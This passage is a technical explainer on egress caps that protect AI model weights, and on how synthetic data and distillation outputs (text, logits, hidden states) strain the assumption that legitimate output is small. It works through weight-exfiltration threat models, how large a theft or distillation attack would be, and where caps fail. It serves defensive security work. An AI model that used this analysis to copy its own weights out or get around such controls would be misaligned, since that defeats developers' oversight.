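# Synthetic data and distillation outputs leaving a cluster that holds AI model weights

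## Why a limit on outbound data protects model weights, and what synthetic data changes

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. The largest language models have trillions of them, which take up terabytes of storage (a terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes). A developer keeps the weights on a weight-holding cluster, a group of machines inside one controlled boundary that stores a protected model's weights and runs the model. The weights need guarding because anyone who steals them can run the model on their own hardware, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

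One way to protect model weights is to enforce a limit on how much data can leave the cluster in a given time. This is called an outbound limit, or egress cap, and it relies on the weights being very large. A chatbot's answer is a few thousand bytes, and the weights are something like a billion times that, so a limit that allows a great many answers can still make stealing the weights take weeks.

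Clusters that hold model weights also produce training data for other models, which is bulkier than answers. Developers have their strong models write this data in enormous numbers of tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, each about four characters long in English. Training data that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the student is usually smaller. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentions producing training data as one use of its internal models. If the student trains outside the cluster, all this text has to cross the boundary where outbound data is limited. The text can take up more space than the weights, and it carries some of the ability that made the weights worth stealing.

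### The argument for a limit

Even if attackers take over every computer in the cluster, hold the administrators' credentials and switch off the alarms, they still have to move the weights out. If the only wire out carries 100 GB (gigabytes, or billions of bytes) a day, they can take at most 100 GB a day (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026, *Text compression can help secure model weights*). The same limit would not protect a company's emails or source code, which are small enough to send out in minutes.

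Ryan Greenblatt set out the argument in February 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* ("exfiltration" means smuggling data out). A cluster runs so much complicated software that nobody can be sure all of it is sound. An upload limit relies instead on counting the bytes that leave on a cable, which is simple enough to do several times over. Greenblatt suggested splitting the fibre so that separate monitors each count the traffic, building some of those monitors from hardware with a different manufacturing history, and choosing a cable that physically cannot carry the weights out quickly. The limit holds even if the machines inside are compromised, provided that the attackers don't control the limiter and have no second way out, such as a signal hidden in the timing of messages.

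An invented example cluster makes the arithmetic concrete, and later calculations return to it. It holds 2 TB of weights (2 trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers, at one byte each) and has an outbound limit of 50 GB a day. The time to copy the weights is their size divided by the outbound rate an attacker could use:

2,000 GB ÷ 50 GB a day = 40 days.

Attackers could cut the time to 20 days if they compressed the weights to half their size before sending them. But the 40-day estimate assumes that they can use the entire allowance, with no customer traffic alongside, and that nobody questions why the line is full.

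The last assumption matters most, because a delay helps only if the defenders use it. Rinberg and colleagues observe that monitoring normally forces a thief to choose between speed and stealth. A thief who can take the whole model in one quick operation avoids that choice, because the weights are gone before anyone can respond. A limit on outbound data prevents this, but it doesn't detect anything by itself. If nobody monitors the cluster, the thief still gets the weights after 40 days.

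A limit on outbound network data doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, or an intruder from using the model inside the cluster without copying it. The Redwood Research post also considers attackers who distil the model inside the cluster into one small enough to send out within the limit. Greenblatt thought this would be really hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for a while. The attackers would have to organise that training themselves, in secret, whereas a developer that makes synthetic data for its own student models has already done the teacher model's part of distillation openly, as planned work.

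### From a blog post to a draft standard

Greenblatt wrote that he was not a security expert and credited colleagues with many of the ideas. He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical break-ins, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting outputs would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. His design was for serving customers. An inner data centre would hold the weights and generate text, an outer one would deal with users, and only compressed answers would pass between them.

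Anthropic implemented a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described its egress bandwidth controls as preliminary, one measure among more than 100. The accompanying report called them experimental, whereas many of the other measures followed established practice. Anthropic's reasoning relies more on detection than Greenblatt's does, because security systems can detect and block the unusual outbound traffic that a theft would produce. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief with deep access would struggle to finish before being noticed. The report doesn't give a figure for the limit. It does mention that imposing limits had the side benefit of making the company work out what data was leaving its systems. Anyone who plans to send synthetic data out needs to do the same inventory first.

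The controls are still in place. In February 2026 Anthropic listed them first among its notable protections for what it called "multi-terabyte model weights", and a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also lists them among the ten controls in that summer's edition. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which. It also excludes the most capable attackers from the scope of these protections, namely states with novel attack techniques and insiders with standing access to the weights.

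*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March 2026, is designed to defend against those attackers. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together engineers from AI labs, data-centre companies and government. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft describes such an operation as the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", a strict form of weight-holding cluster, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware caps the rate at which data can pass from an enclave into the larger network, and the cap is supposed to hold even when nobody notices an attempted theft. Version 0.1 does not set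 a figure for the cap, which is to be fitted to the size of the model and the threat.

Thiergart and colleagues assume, in relying on the cap, that the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs" crossing the boundary, and they add that if this fails, "alternative controls are required". They don't specify those controls, but they suggest ways to keep the assumption true, such as moving data-hungry systems into the enclave or discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. A developer whose enclave generates training data for student models elsewhere has to check the assumption before relying on the cap, because the required output may be larger than the model weights.

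The question is becoming practical. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, to measure how much productivity would be lost. It planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. Any training data those models write for use elsewhere will then have to leave the isolated environment.

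### The size premise and the asset premise

The case for an outbound limit depends on two premises, which are easy to confuse because people tend to accept both for ordinary chatbot traffic.

The size premise is that legitimate output is small compared with the weights. A developer cannot set the limit below what it needs to send, so if legitimate output is too large, the limit will be too high to stop a thief. In the comments under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a defender of the proposal called it "a core assumption" that total outflow and weights are of comparable scale. That requirement is looser than the draft standard's, but customer traffic alone may make it hard to meet, since Rinberg and colleagues guess that OpenAI produces about one frontier model's worth of text a day.

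Synthetic data can make the size premise false. Suppose the example cluster has to deliver a trillion tokens from one generation run (a job that produces a body of synthetic data). At four bytes a token, that is 4 TB, twice the size of the weights, and it would take 80 days to leave at 50 GB a day. If the student model's engineers want the data within a week, the limit has to rise to about 570 GB a day, and an attacker who could use that full allowance could copy the weights out in three and a half days.

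The asset premise is that the weights are what needs protecting. Anthropic adopted this premise in 2025, saying it feared that someone would use a model over many sessions to help build a weapon, which requires a working model without safeguards. Its report left other intellectual property to the wider security programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts proprietary algorithms and training data, as well as weights, as the data assets of an AI data centre. RAND, the policy research organisation, warns that algorithmic insights can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation or a visible screen, where a bandwidth limit will not stop them.

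The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists several critical assets besides the protected models: research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs "which could be used to distill or reverse engineer" a model. Teacher outputs fit that last description because they are produced for distillation. The draft's bandwidth cap has to let these outputs out of the enclave, but in the SL5 design they land in a network that is itself sealed off. A developer that adopts the cap without the sealed network loses that second protection.

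By Anthropic's definition, a distillation attack can succeed with little data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful attack as one where the attacker gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on the agentic tests the company considers high-risk, which cover coding, cyber-offence and biology. At an assumed 25,000 tokens per transcript, 10,000 transcripts make 1 GB, which could leave the example cluster in about half an hour without exceeding its limit.

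Either premise can fail while the other holds, and each failure needs a different remedy. If a developer has its model rephrase a large part of the public web, the output is huge but arguably not very secret. The developer could ease the volume problem by sending less data out or by training the student model inside the boundary. Ten thousand worked solutions to hard programming problems, including the teacher model's reasoning, would fit under any limit that still lets the cluster do its work. If they are worth stealing, they need some protection other than the limit.

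None of this makes the weights less worth guarding. According to the same account, the August report observes that each legitimate route a developer closes, including distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A developer that gets better at protecting its outputs should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights from the cluster.

### Why a one-way device does not settle the matter

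One possible alternative to limiting outbound data from a cluster that holds model weights is a data diode, an older tool that security engineers use for isolated networks. A data diode is a link built so that data can physically travel in only one direction. The draft standard reproduces US government guidance that lists hardware for one-way flows among the ways to control information. The Redwood Research post also considers physically one-way cables, though Greenblatt did not know how easy they would be to arrange.

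A diode that guards secrets normally points inward, so the protected side can receive files but send nothing back. A cluster that holds weights can use such diodes for incoming traffic, such as prompts, software and documents to rewrite. Greenblatt wanted one-way cables for this purpose, expecting far more data to come in than go out. Because these cables can't carry anything out, the developer has fewer cables to meter. But the cluster would still need an outbound link to deliver synthetic data.

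A diode turned to face outward lets data leave and blocks traffic from coming in over the same link. Operators of industrial plants use outward diodes to publish readings from their machinery without giving anyone a path to send commands in. This protects the plant from interference but doesn't keep the readings secret. On a cluster that holds weights, an outward diode would usefully stop an attacker from steering malicious software over that link. Software already inside could still send the weights out through it as fast as the link allows, and 2 TB of weights would pass as easily as 2 TB of training text. The developer still has to decide how many bytes may leave each day and how to make sure they are the bytes it meant to send.

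## How many bytes each kind of model output takes

The estimate of 4 TB for a trillion tokens in the example cluster assumes that the teacher sends only plain text. The teacher can also send scores for the alternatives to each token. If it sends a score for every possible token, the same trillion tokens take hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB).

### Text, with or without the reasoning

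A token of English text takes about four bytes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta's FAIR laboratory, uses an average of 4.5 bytes for Llama 3, Meta's family of openly released models. A developer could instead send each token's number in the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. This makes little difference, because a vocabulary of 100,000 entries needs 17 bits per token, which rounds up to three bytes.

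Reasoning traces take the same number of bytes per token as other text, but they contain many more tokens. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained student models at NVIDIA on 536,258 chat examples that included the reasoning. These averaged about 1,689 tokens, or 6.8 kB of text, after the researchers dropped everything over 8,192 tokens. A bare answer of 100 tokens would take 400 bytes, so keeping the reasoning can easily multiply the volume by ten. Discarding the reasoning, as the SL5 draft suggests, would remove most of that volume, but in distillation the student is often supposed to learn the reasoning.

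### From one number per token to all of them

To predict the next token, a language model computes logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. A student model can be trained on a teacher model's logits or probabilities, including those the teacher computes at each position in existing text that it didn't write. If that text is already stored where the student is trained, only the numbers need to leave the cluster. Otherwise the text adds its usual four bytes per token.

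The smallest useful addition to plain text is one number per token, the log-probability the teacher gave that token. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a cache of this kind that uses 32-bit numbers, so it adds four bytes per token and doubles the size of the data.

At the other extreme, the teacher outputs every logit, so each token of text takes the vocabulary size times the bytes per value. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its logits take 128 kB per token of text at one byte per value, 257 kB at two and 513 kB at four.

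Published storage totals can differ by a factor of four because they assume different numbers of bytes per value, and they don't always state the assumption clearly. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Samsung, puts the full logits for a trillion tokens at 128 PB with Llama 3's vocabulary. That is 128,000 bytes a token, or one byte per value. Marathe and colleagues assume four bytes per value and arrive at 1,026 PB for two trillion tokens. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues, 2026) gives 10,000 TB for 100 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, which is also one byte per value, although its text gives 16-bit numbers and 200 kB a token. Dividing a total by the number of tokens and the vocabulary size gives the bytes per value, which should be checked before the figure is reused.

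Most developers who store logits keep only some of them, commonly through top-k truncation, which keeps the logits of the k highest-scoring tokens at each position. Each entry needs an index as well as a value so the receiver knows which token the score belongs to. Each position therefore takes k times the combined bytes of one index and one value.

- Marathe and colleagues use four bytes for the value and four for the index, plus four for the token itself. At k = 600 that makes 4,804 bytes, or about 4.8 kB a token.
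- Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, count two bytes for the value and four for the index, which makes 1,536 bytes at k = 256.
- Anshumann and colleagues squeeze an entry into three bytes, with 17 bits for the index and seven for the probability. Tavor and colleagues keep 64 entries in the same format, so they need 192 bytes a token and 19.2 TB for 100 billion tokens.

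The formula also matches the size of a real cache. Ghita and Desai stored 15 logits at each of 905.7 million positions, along with the scores of the two markers that open and close the model's reasoning. The files took up 116 GB, or 128 bytes per position, which equals 15 entries at eight bytes each plus two scores at four bytes each.

### Hidden states and other activations

Full logits take far more space than the information in them requires. A model computes them by multiplying its final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a fixed matrix called the output layer. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes each, while the full logits take 303,872 bytes. Anyone who holds the output layer can rebuild the logits from the hidden state. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a small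 student for 200 steps, the loss from stored hidden states exactly matched the loss from a live teacher at every step.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses this method within its own training system. According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), holding full logits from all the teacher models is "prohibitive, even when spooled to disk", so the system stores the last layer's hidden states and reconstructs the logits when they are needed to train the student.

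A developer that saves bytes by sending hidden states to an outside student also has to send the teacher's output layer, which is part of the weights it wants to protect. In Qwen3-8B, that layer has 151,936 × 4,096 parameters, about 620 million or 1.2 GB, which is roughly 8% of the model. Sending full logits may not keep the layer secret either, since Khanbayov and Kurban cite several papers showing that outsiders can recover a model's output layer from its responses to queries.

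Some methods also train the student on the teacher's internal activations. *OPRD* (2026) matches the hidden states of all 28 layers of a small model, each 1,536 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, that is 28 × 1,536 × 2 = 86,016 bytes per token. The method uses up to the last 2,000 tokens of each response, so a long response takes up to 172 MB. These activations are still smaller than the full logits, but activation size grows with the teacher's depth and width, whereas logit size depends only on its vocabulary. A hypothetical large teacher with 100 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, would produce 3.3 MB of activations per token, about ten times the size of Qwen3-8B's full logits.

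### What a student gains from logits

Text records which token came next, and logits also record how likely the alternatives were. If a model continues "she put the kettle on the" with "stove", the logits would show that "hob" was nearly as likely and "moon" was not, so a student model learns more from each position.

Anshumann and colleagues measured the gain by training a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens of web text, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the teacher. Compared with training on the web text alone, adding the teacher's full logits lowered the student's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from 2.37 to 2.34 and raised its average score on a set of language tests from 55.6 to 57.5. The advantage in test scores grew to about four points after both students had been trained to follow instructions. Both students learned from existing web text,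 so the experiment does not measure how logits compare with text that the teacher wrote.

The gain from distillation also shrinks as training gets longer. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, an Apple study, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training up to a budget that grew with the size of the student, but with enough data or computing power, ordinary training reached a loss at least as low. So the longest runs, which produce the most logits, may benefit least from them.

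Logits don't help with every subject, either. In *Let the Data Decide*, Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) compared training on logits with training on plain text at Baidu, continuing from the same starting model on the same data. The student trained on logits did better on common sense, factual retrieval and reading comprehension, while the one trained on plain text did better on mathematics and hard reasoning. A mixed recipe, with plain text for mathematics and code and logits for everything else, gave better overall results than either. The researchers found that on mathematics and code the teacher already put most of its probability on the token that appeared in the text, so the logits probably added little information. A developer that followed this recipe would have no logits to send for mathematics and code.

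### What truncation costs

Busbridge and colleagues also tested truncation by training a student on only the teacher's 128 most probable tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768. Its validation loss was 0.11 nats (natural-logarithm units) higher than that of a student trained on the full distribution, which means it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. The penalty was no longer measurable when ordinary next-token prediction made up 30% of the training objective.

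Anshumann and colleagues explain why truncation harms the student. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, and spreads the remaining 20% over thousands of others. A student that sees only the top three learns to give them 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and everything else zero. It becomes overconfident about common tokens and learns nothing about rare ones. The researchers trained students of 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The loss was 2.75 with full logits, 2.81 with no teacher, and 2.87 with the top 12 logits, so training on the truncated logits was worse than having no teacher. Truncation came close to the full-logit result only at about 300 logits.

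To fix this, they draw 50 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position, with repeats allowed, and store how often each one came up. Likely tokens come up many times, so the 50 draws produce only about 12 different tokens. A token with a probability of one in a thousand turns up at about one position in twenty and is then recorded with a probability of one fiftieth, which averages out to the correct value. The estimate is noisy at any single position but unbiased, and each count fits into seven bits without rounding.

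With these 12 tokens the small student reached a loss of 2.75, the same as with full logits. The researchers also compared the direction in which each method pushed the student's weights during training. Sampling came within 4 degrees of the direction that full logits gave, whereas the top 12 were off by 58 degrees and even the top 300 by 30. The result held for the 3-billion-parameter student:

| What the 3-billion-parameter student saw | Loss | Calibration error |
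|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.37 | 0.3% |
| Top 12 logits | 2.50 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 logits | 2.40 | 1.8% |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% |
| Full logits | 2.34 | 0.2% |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Twelve sampled tokens take 36 bytes, less than a thousandth of the data in the full logits, but gave the student nearly all the benefit of the full logits. Samsung's researchers did not test a student larger than 3 billion parameters. Tavor and colleagues preferred 64 entries to 12 because training was more stable.

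To reduce the number of examples, Tavor and colleagues had the student read the training text first, then kept logits only for the 20% on which it was most uncertain. This would cut the logits from 19.2 TB to 3.84 TB. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 64.4% on average, up from 61.9% before distillation and the same as with full logits for every example. However, they trained on only 80 million tokens, so the terabyte figures are projections for a run more than a thousand times as long.

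Several other papers from 2026 report that even plain top-k truncation does little harm. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, found that a student trained on a stored top 100 had almost the same training loss as one trained with a live teacher. In *CSD* (2026), keeping only the top 128 lowered a five-task average by a quarter of a point. Ghita and Desai kept 15 of the 151,936 logits and saw no drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (47.7%, against 47.4% with full logits). The teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 90% of the probability at 99% of positions. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the top 16 because they hold most of the probability.

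Two results give reason for caution about the figure of 15. First, all of Ghita and Desai's distilled students in that experiment scored below the model they had started from, which the researchers attribute to the training text. The experiment therefore compared two formats in a setting where training wasn't improving the student. Second, with NVIDIA's own Nemotron models, 131 logits were enough, but students trained on 26 or 13 never produced the marker that ends their reasoning, and the researchers could not score them.

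The papers probably disagree about truncation partly because they started with different kinds of students and measured different things. The Apple and Samsung teams trained students from scratch and looked at loss or calibration. The more reassuring papers started from capable models, and most of them counted correct answers, which a student can give even when its probabilities for everything else are wrong.

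Khanbayov and Kurban show how this can happen when the training method rescales both models' probabilities to the tokens kept, as Ghita and Desai's does. They prove that such training does not control how much total probability the student gives to the tokens left out, so that share can drift. In their experiments, the effect was modest when students learned from fixed text. Going from 64 logits to 1,024 improved the match with the teacher by a factor of 1.13, while the choice of teacher and student changed it by a factor of 1.92. The effect was severe when the student trained on its own writing (on-policy distillation). Where the teacher was least certain, the mismatch was 4.03 with the top 100 logits and 0.59 with all of them. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which kinds of training would suffer most from truncation, but their prediction failed. For now, a developer has to test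 a value of k on its own models before relying on it.

### The formats side by side

The sizes below are before compression. All rows except the first two exclude the text itself, which adds four bytes per token if the student's side doesn't already have it. The last column gives the number of tokens that fit within the example cluster's daily limit of 50 GB.

| Output | How the size comes about | Bytes per token | Tokens in 50 GB |
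|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | about 4 characters | 4 | 12.5 billion |
| Text with reasoning traces | the same, with many more tokens per answer | 4 | 12.5 billion |
| Log-probability of one token | one 4-byte number | 4 | 12.5 billion |
| 12 sampled logits | 12 × 3 | 36 | 1.4 billion |
| Top 15 logits and two markers | 15 × 8 + 2 × 4 | 128 | 390 million |
| 64 sampled logits | 64 × 3 | 192 | 260 million |
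| Top 256 logits | 256 × 6 | 1,536 | 33 million |
| Top 600 logits | 600 × 8 | 4,800 | 10 million |
| Final hidden state, Qwen3-8B | 4,096 × 2 | 8,192 | 6 million |
| Activations of all layers, small model | 28 × 1,536 × 2 | 86,016 | 580,000 |
| Full logits, Qwen3-8B | 151,936 × 2 | 303,872 | 165,000 |
| Full logits, Llama 3 | 128,256 × 4 | 513,024 | 97,000 |
| Activations of all layers, invented large model | 100 × 16,384 × 2 | 3,276,800 | 15,000 |

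Full logits from Qwen3-8B take about 76,000 times as much space as plain text. The developer determines this factor by choosing the output format before the teacher generates any tokens. A trillion tokens would take 80 days to leave the example cluster as plain text, about two years with the 12 sampled logits, and more than 16,000 years with full logits.

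## How the volume of synthetic data compares with the weights

The volume ratio compares a generation run with the weights of the model that does the generating. It is the number of bytes the run sends out divided by the size of those weights:

volume ratio = tokens × bytes per token ÷ size of the weights.

If the ratio is far below 1, the size premise holds for that run. The ratio reaches 1 at the break-even token count, which is the size of the weights divided by the bytes per token. The example cluster holds 2 TB of weights and sends plain text at four bytes per token, so its break-even count is 500 billion tokens.

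Adding 64 sampled logits per token, which take up 192 bytes, lowers the break-even count to about 10 billion tokens. Adding full logits over Llama 3's vocabulary, at four bytes per value, lowers it to 3.9 million tokens, or 390 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each.

If a thief could compress the weights to half their size, the break-even count would also halve, to 250 billion tokens of text. Each token counts only once, even if the student model trains on it several times, because every training pass can use the same copy.

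The ratio also shows how much protection a deadline costs. Suppose a run has to leave within a certain number of days, and the developer sets the outbound limit just high enough. A thief who could use the whole limit would then need

time to copy the weights = delivery time ÷ volume ratio.

The formula holds for a model of any size.

### Three runs on the example cluster

The three runs below cover the range a developer is likely to encounter. The first produces a million samples of 10,000 tokens each for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. The second produces a trillion tokens of text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text in bulk. The third produces 64 sampled logits for each of those trillion tokens, and assumes the text is already stored where the student model is trained.

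| Run | Tokens | Data to send | Volume ratio | Days at 50 GB a day | Time to copy the weights if the run leaves in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training set, text | 10 billion | 40 GB | 0.02 | 0.8 | 350 days |
| Pretraining set, text | 1 trillion | 4 TB | 2 | 80 | 3.5 days |
| Pretraining set, 64 sampled logits | 1 trillion | 192 TB | 96 | 3,840 | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The developer could send the post-training set within a single day's allowance under the existing limit, but sending the pretraining logits would take more than ten years.

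Output format can affect the volume of data as much as the purpose of the run does. If the developer sends 64 sampled logits with each token of the post-training set, the set grows from 40 GB to 1.92 TB, almost exactly the size of the weights.

### Post-training sets are small, unless the teacher is small too

The sample length in the first run is realistic. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a supervised set of about 2.27 million prompts with reasoning traces and answers. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 45.4 billion tokens in two passes over this set, so the set holds about 22.7 billion tokens, an average of about 10,000 per sample. As text, the set is roughly 91 GB. It would leave the example cluster in under two days, with a volume ratio of 0.045.

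Published token totals don't always distinguish repeated passes over the same data from distinct tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, and using that figure would double the estimate of the data that has to move. For SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, it gives 37.5 billion unique post-training tokens. At four bytes each, those take up 150 GB, still only 7.5% of the size of the example cluster's weights.

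These sets may grow. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, puts its supervised set at 20 billion tokens and thinks that making it ten times larger would be "very reasonable". Two hundred billion tokens would take up 800 GB, or 0.4 times the size of the weights. Sending that much data within a week would require a transfer limit high enough for a thief to copy the weights in 17.5 days, which is a much weaker defence than a limit that makes the theft take 350 days.

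All these ratios are for a teacher with 2 TB of weights, but Olmo 3's main teachers were smaller. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, generated most of the mathematics, code and instruction-following samples, and the larger DeepSeek R1 generated most of the rest. QwQ-32B's samples make up roughly three-quarters of the total. If they are of average length, they take up about 70 GB, while the model's weights take up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. A developer with a secret model of that size could not protect it by limiting outbound data, because even a modest post-training set would be larger than the model.

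The same problem arises when a cluster holds several models. A limit of 50 GB a day delays the theft of a 2 TB model by 40 days, but the theft of a 100 GB specialist model by only 2 days. The developer has to work out the ratio for each model it wants to protect, and it will be worst for the smallest model.

Olmo 3's developers also used closed models from OpenAI, which are more relevant to protected weights. They give the size of only one of the resulting datasets, and it was small: 850 million tokens, or 3.4 GB. GPT-4.1 produced it by rewriting a collection of mathematical reasoning for clarity while keeping all of the reasoning. The developers also had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write reasoning traces for problems whose answers a program could check. In one test, about 250 million tokens of this data (1 GB) improved mathematics and coding scores by one or two points.

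Post-training text generated by a frontier model is much smaller than the model's weights. This doesn't hold for small teacher models or for runs that include many logits.

### Pretraining sets are large, but small models can write many of them

Pretraining sets can be hundreds of times larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters, built by the American company Arcee AI and its partners. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it: about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 800 billion of code. DatologyAI says it generated the tokens on clusters of up to 2,048 H100 processors.

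At four bytes per token, 8 trillion tokens take up 32 TB, which is 16 times the size of the example cluster's weights and would need 640 days to leave. The true figure may be closer to 39 TB, because Sirovatka and colleagues measured 4.84 bytes per token on English web text with Trinity's own tokenizer. On reasoning traces they measured 3.67 bytes. The four-byte rule can therefore be off by about a fifth, which is far too little to change the conclusion for a run of this size.

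Whether such a flow threatens a protected model depends on which model wrote the data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), the DatologyAI study that Trinity's web data builds on, distinguishes two ways of making synthetic pretraining data. In the generator-driven approach, a large model writes textbooks, stories or articles from its own knowledge. In source rephrasing, a model rewrites existing documents, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers. The knowledge comes from the document, so the model mostly needs to rewrite well.

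Small models seem to be good enough at rewriting. DatologyAI found diminishing returns above 3 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter only marginally better than a 3-billion one. Small models therefore probably produced Trinity's web data, although its method extended BeyondWeb and may have used larger models for some of the text.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested the size of the rewriter more systematically. They used five sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model to turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions, then trained models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half ordinary web text. A model trained this way, with 1.2 billion parameters, averaged 15.31 on 12 benchmarks when the 1-billion-parameter Gemma had written the synthetic data, 14.76 when the 27-billion-parameter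 Gemma had, and 13.80 when the smallest Gemma, with 270 million parameters, had.

A larger student might gain more from a larger rewriter, so the researchers repeated the test with students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. The largest student scored 16.85 with data from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, 17.06 with the 12-billion and 16.69 with the 27-billion. The one exception they found was a more complicated prompt, which asks the model to plan before rewriting. It worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model, still tiny by frontier standards, than with a 1-billion one.

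Niklaus and colleagues then used SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, just under the example cluster's break-even count. The text takes about 1.9 TB, roughly 570 times the size of SmolLM2's own weights, which take 3.4 GB at two bytes per parameter. This ratio doesn't matter for security because the weights are public. A developer could produce the whole dataset on ordinary machines next to the cluster where the student trains, and send nothing out of the weight-holding cluster.

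A recipe from the company PleIAs shows how a frontier model can contribute without writing the bulk of the data. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, an entirely synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that replaces pretraining and post-training with a single stage. The generation has two steps:

1. A frontier model writes example questions, reasoning traces and answers, and the developers use these to fine-tune smaller models. One is a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters that learns to write varied questions.
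2. The smaller models write the dataset itself, working from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and other reference pages. For arithmetic, the developers used Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, which they found more accurate than Gemma.

All of SYNTH would take 320 GB, or 16% of the example cluster's weights. If a protected model served as the frontier model, only the teaching examples from step 1 would have to leave its cluster. A hypothetical set of 100,000 examples at 2,000 tokens each would come to 800 MB, which the example cluster could send in under half an hour. The models trained on SYNTH are small (the main one has 600 million parameters) and lag on tests of broad web knowledge. So the method has not been shown to produce a strong student, but it does separate the work that needs a strong teacher from the work of generating most of the data.

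NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, another large dataset, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, according to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*. DatologyAI's study says small rewriting models produced it. The table compares the published datasets with the example cluster's 2 TB of weights, as if the cluster's own model had written the datasets.

| Dataset | Synthetic tokens | Size as text | Volume ratio on the example cluster | What wrote it |
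|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, pretraining | over 8 trillion | 32 TB | 16 | probably small models, at least for web text |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.9 trillion | 7.6 TB | 3.8 | small models |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 1.9 TB | 0.97 | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters |
| SYNTH | almost 80 billion | 320 GB | 0.16 | small models taught by a frontier model |
| Olmo 3, supervised set | 22.7 billion | 91 GB | 0.045 | mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |

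The largest sets appear to come mostly from the smallest models. Using small models saves money, so developers have a reason to do it whether or not they care about security. Niklaus and colleagues report that their method costs up to 30 times less than earlier ones. A developer that plans to have its best model rephrase the web should first test whether an open model with a few billion parameters does the job as well. If it does, using it avoids the volume problem.

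This evidence is limited to students with at most 8 billion parameters and to tests that mostly covered general knowledge, reading and simple reasoning. It also concerns rewriting, whereas when a model solves a hard problem or carries out a long programming task, the useful content comes from the model itself, and a small model may be unable to supply it. *It's All Training* says that many frontier labs have begun building internal pretraining datasets from state-of-the-art models, including reasoning traces, and that none of these datasets are public. If a lab has its protected model write a trillion tokens of this kind, the second worked run applies in full, and no open model can do the work instead.

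Pretraining logits are harder to generate with another model, because the student is supposed to learn the strong teacher's probabilities, which that teacher has to compute. A developer could use an open teacher, but would then be distilling a different model.

### Ordinary user traffic can also exceed the weights

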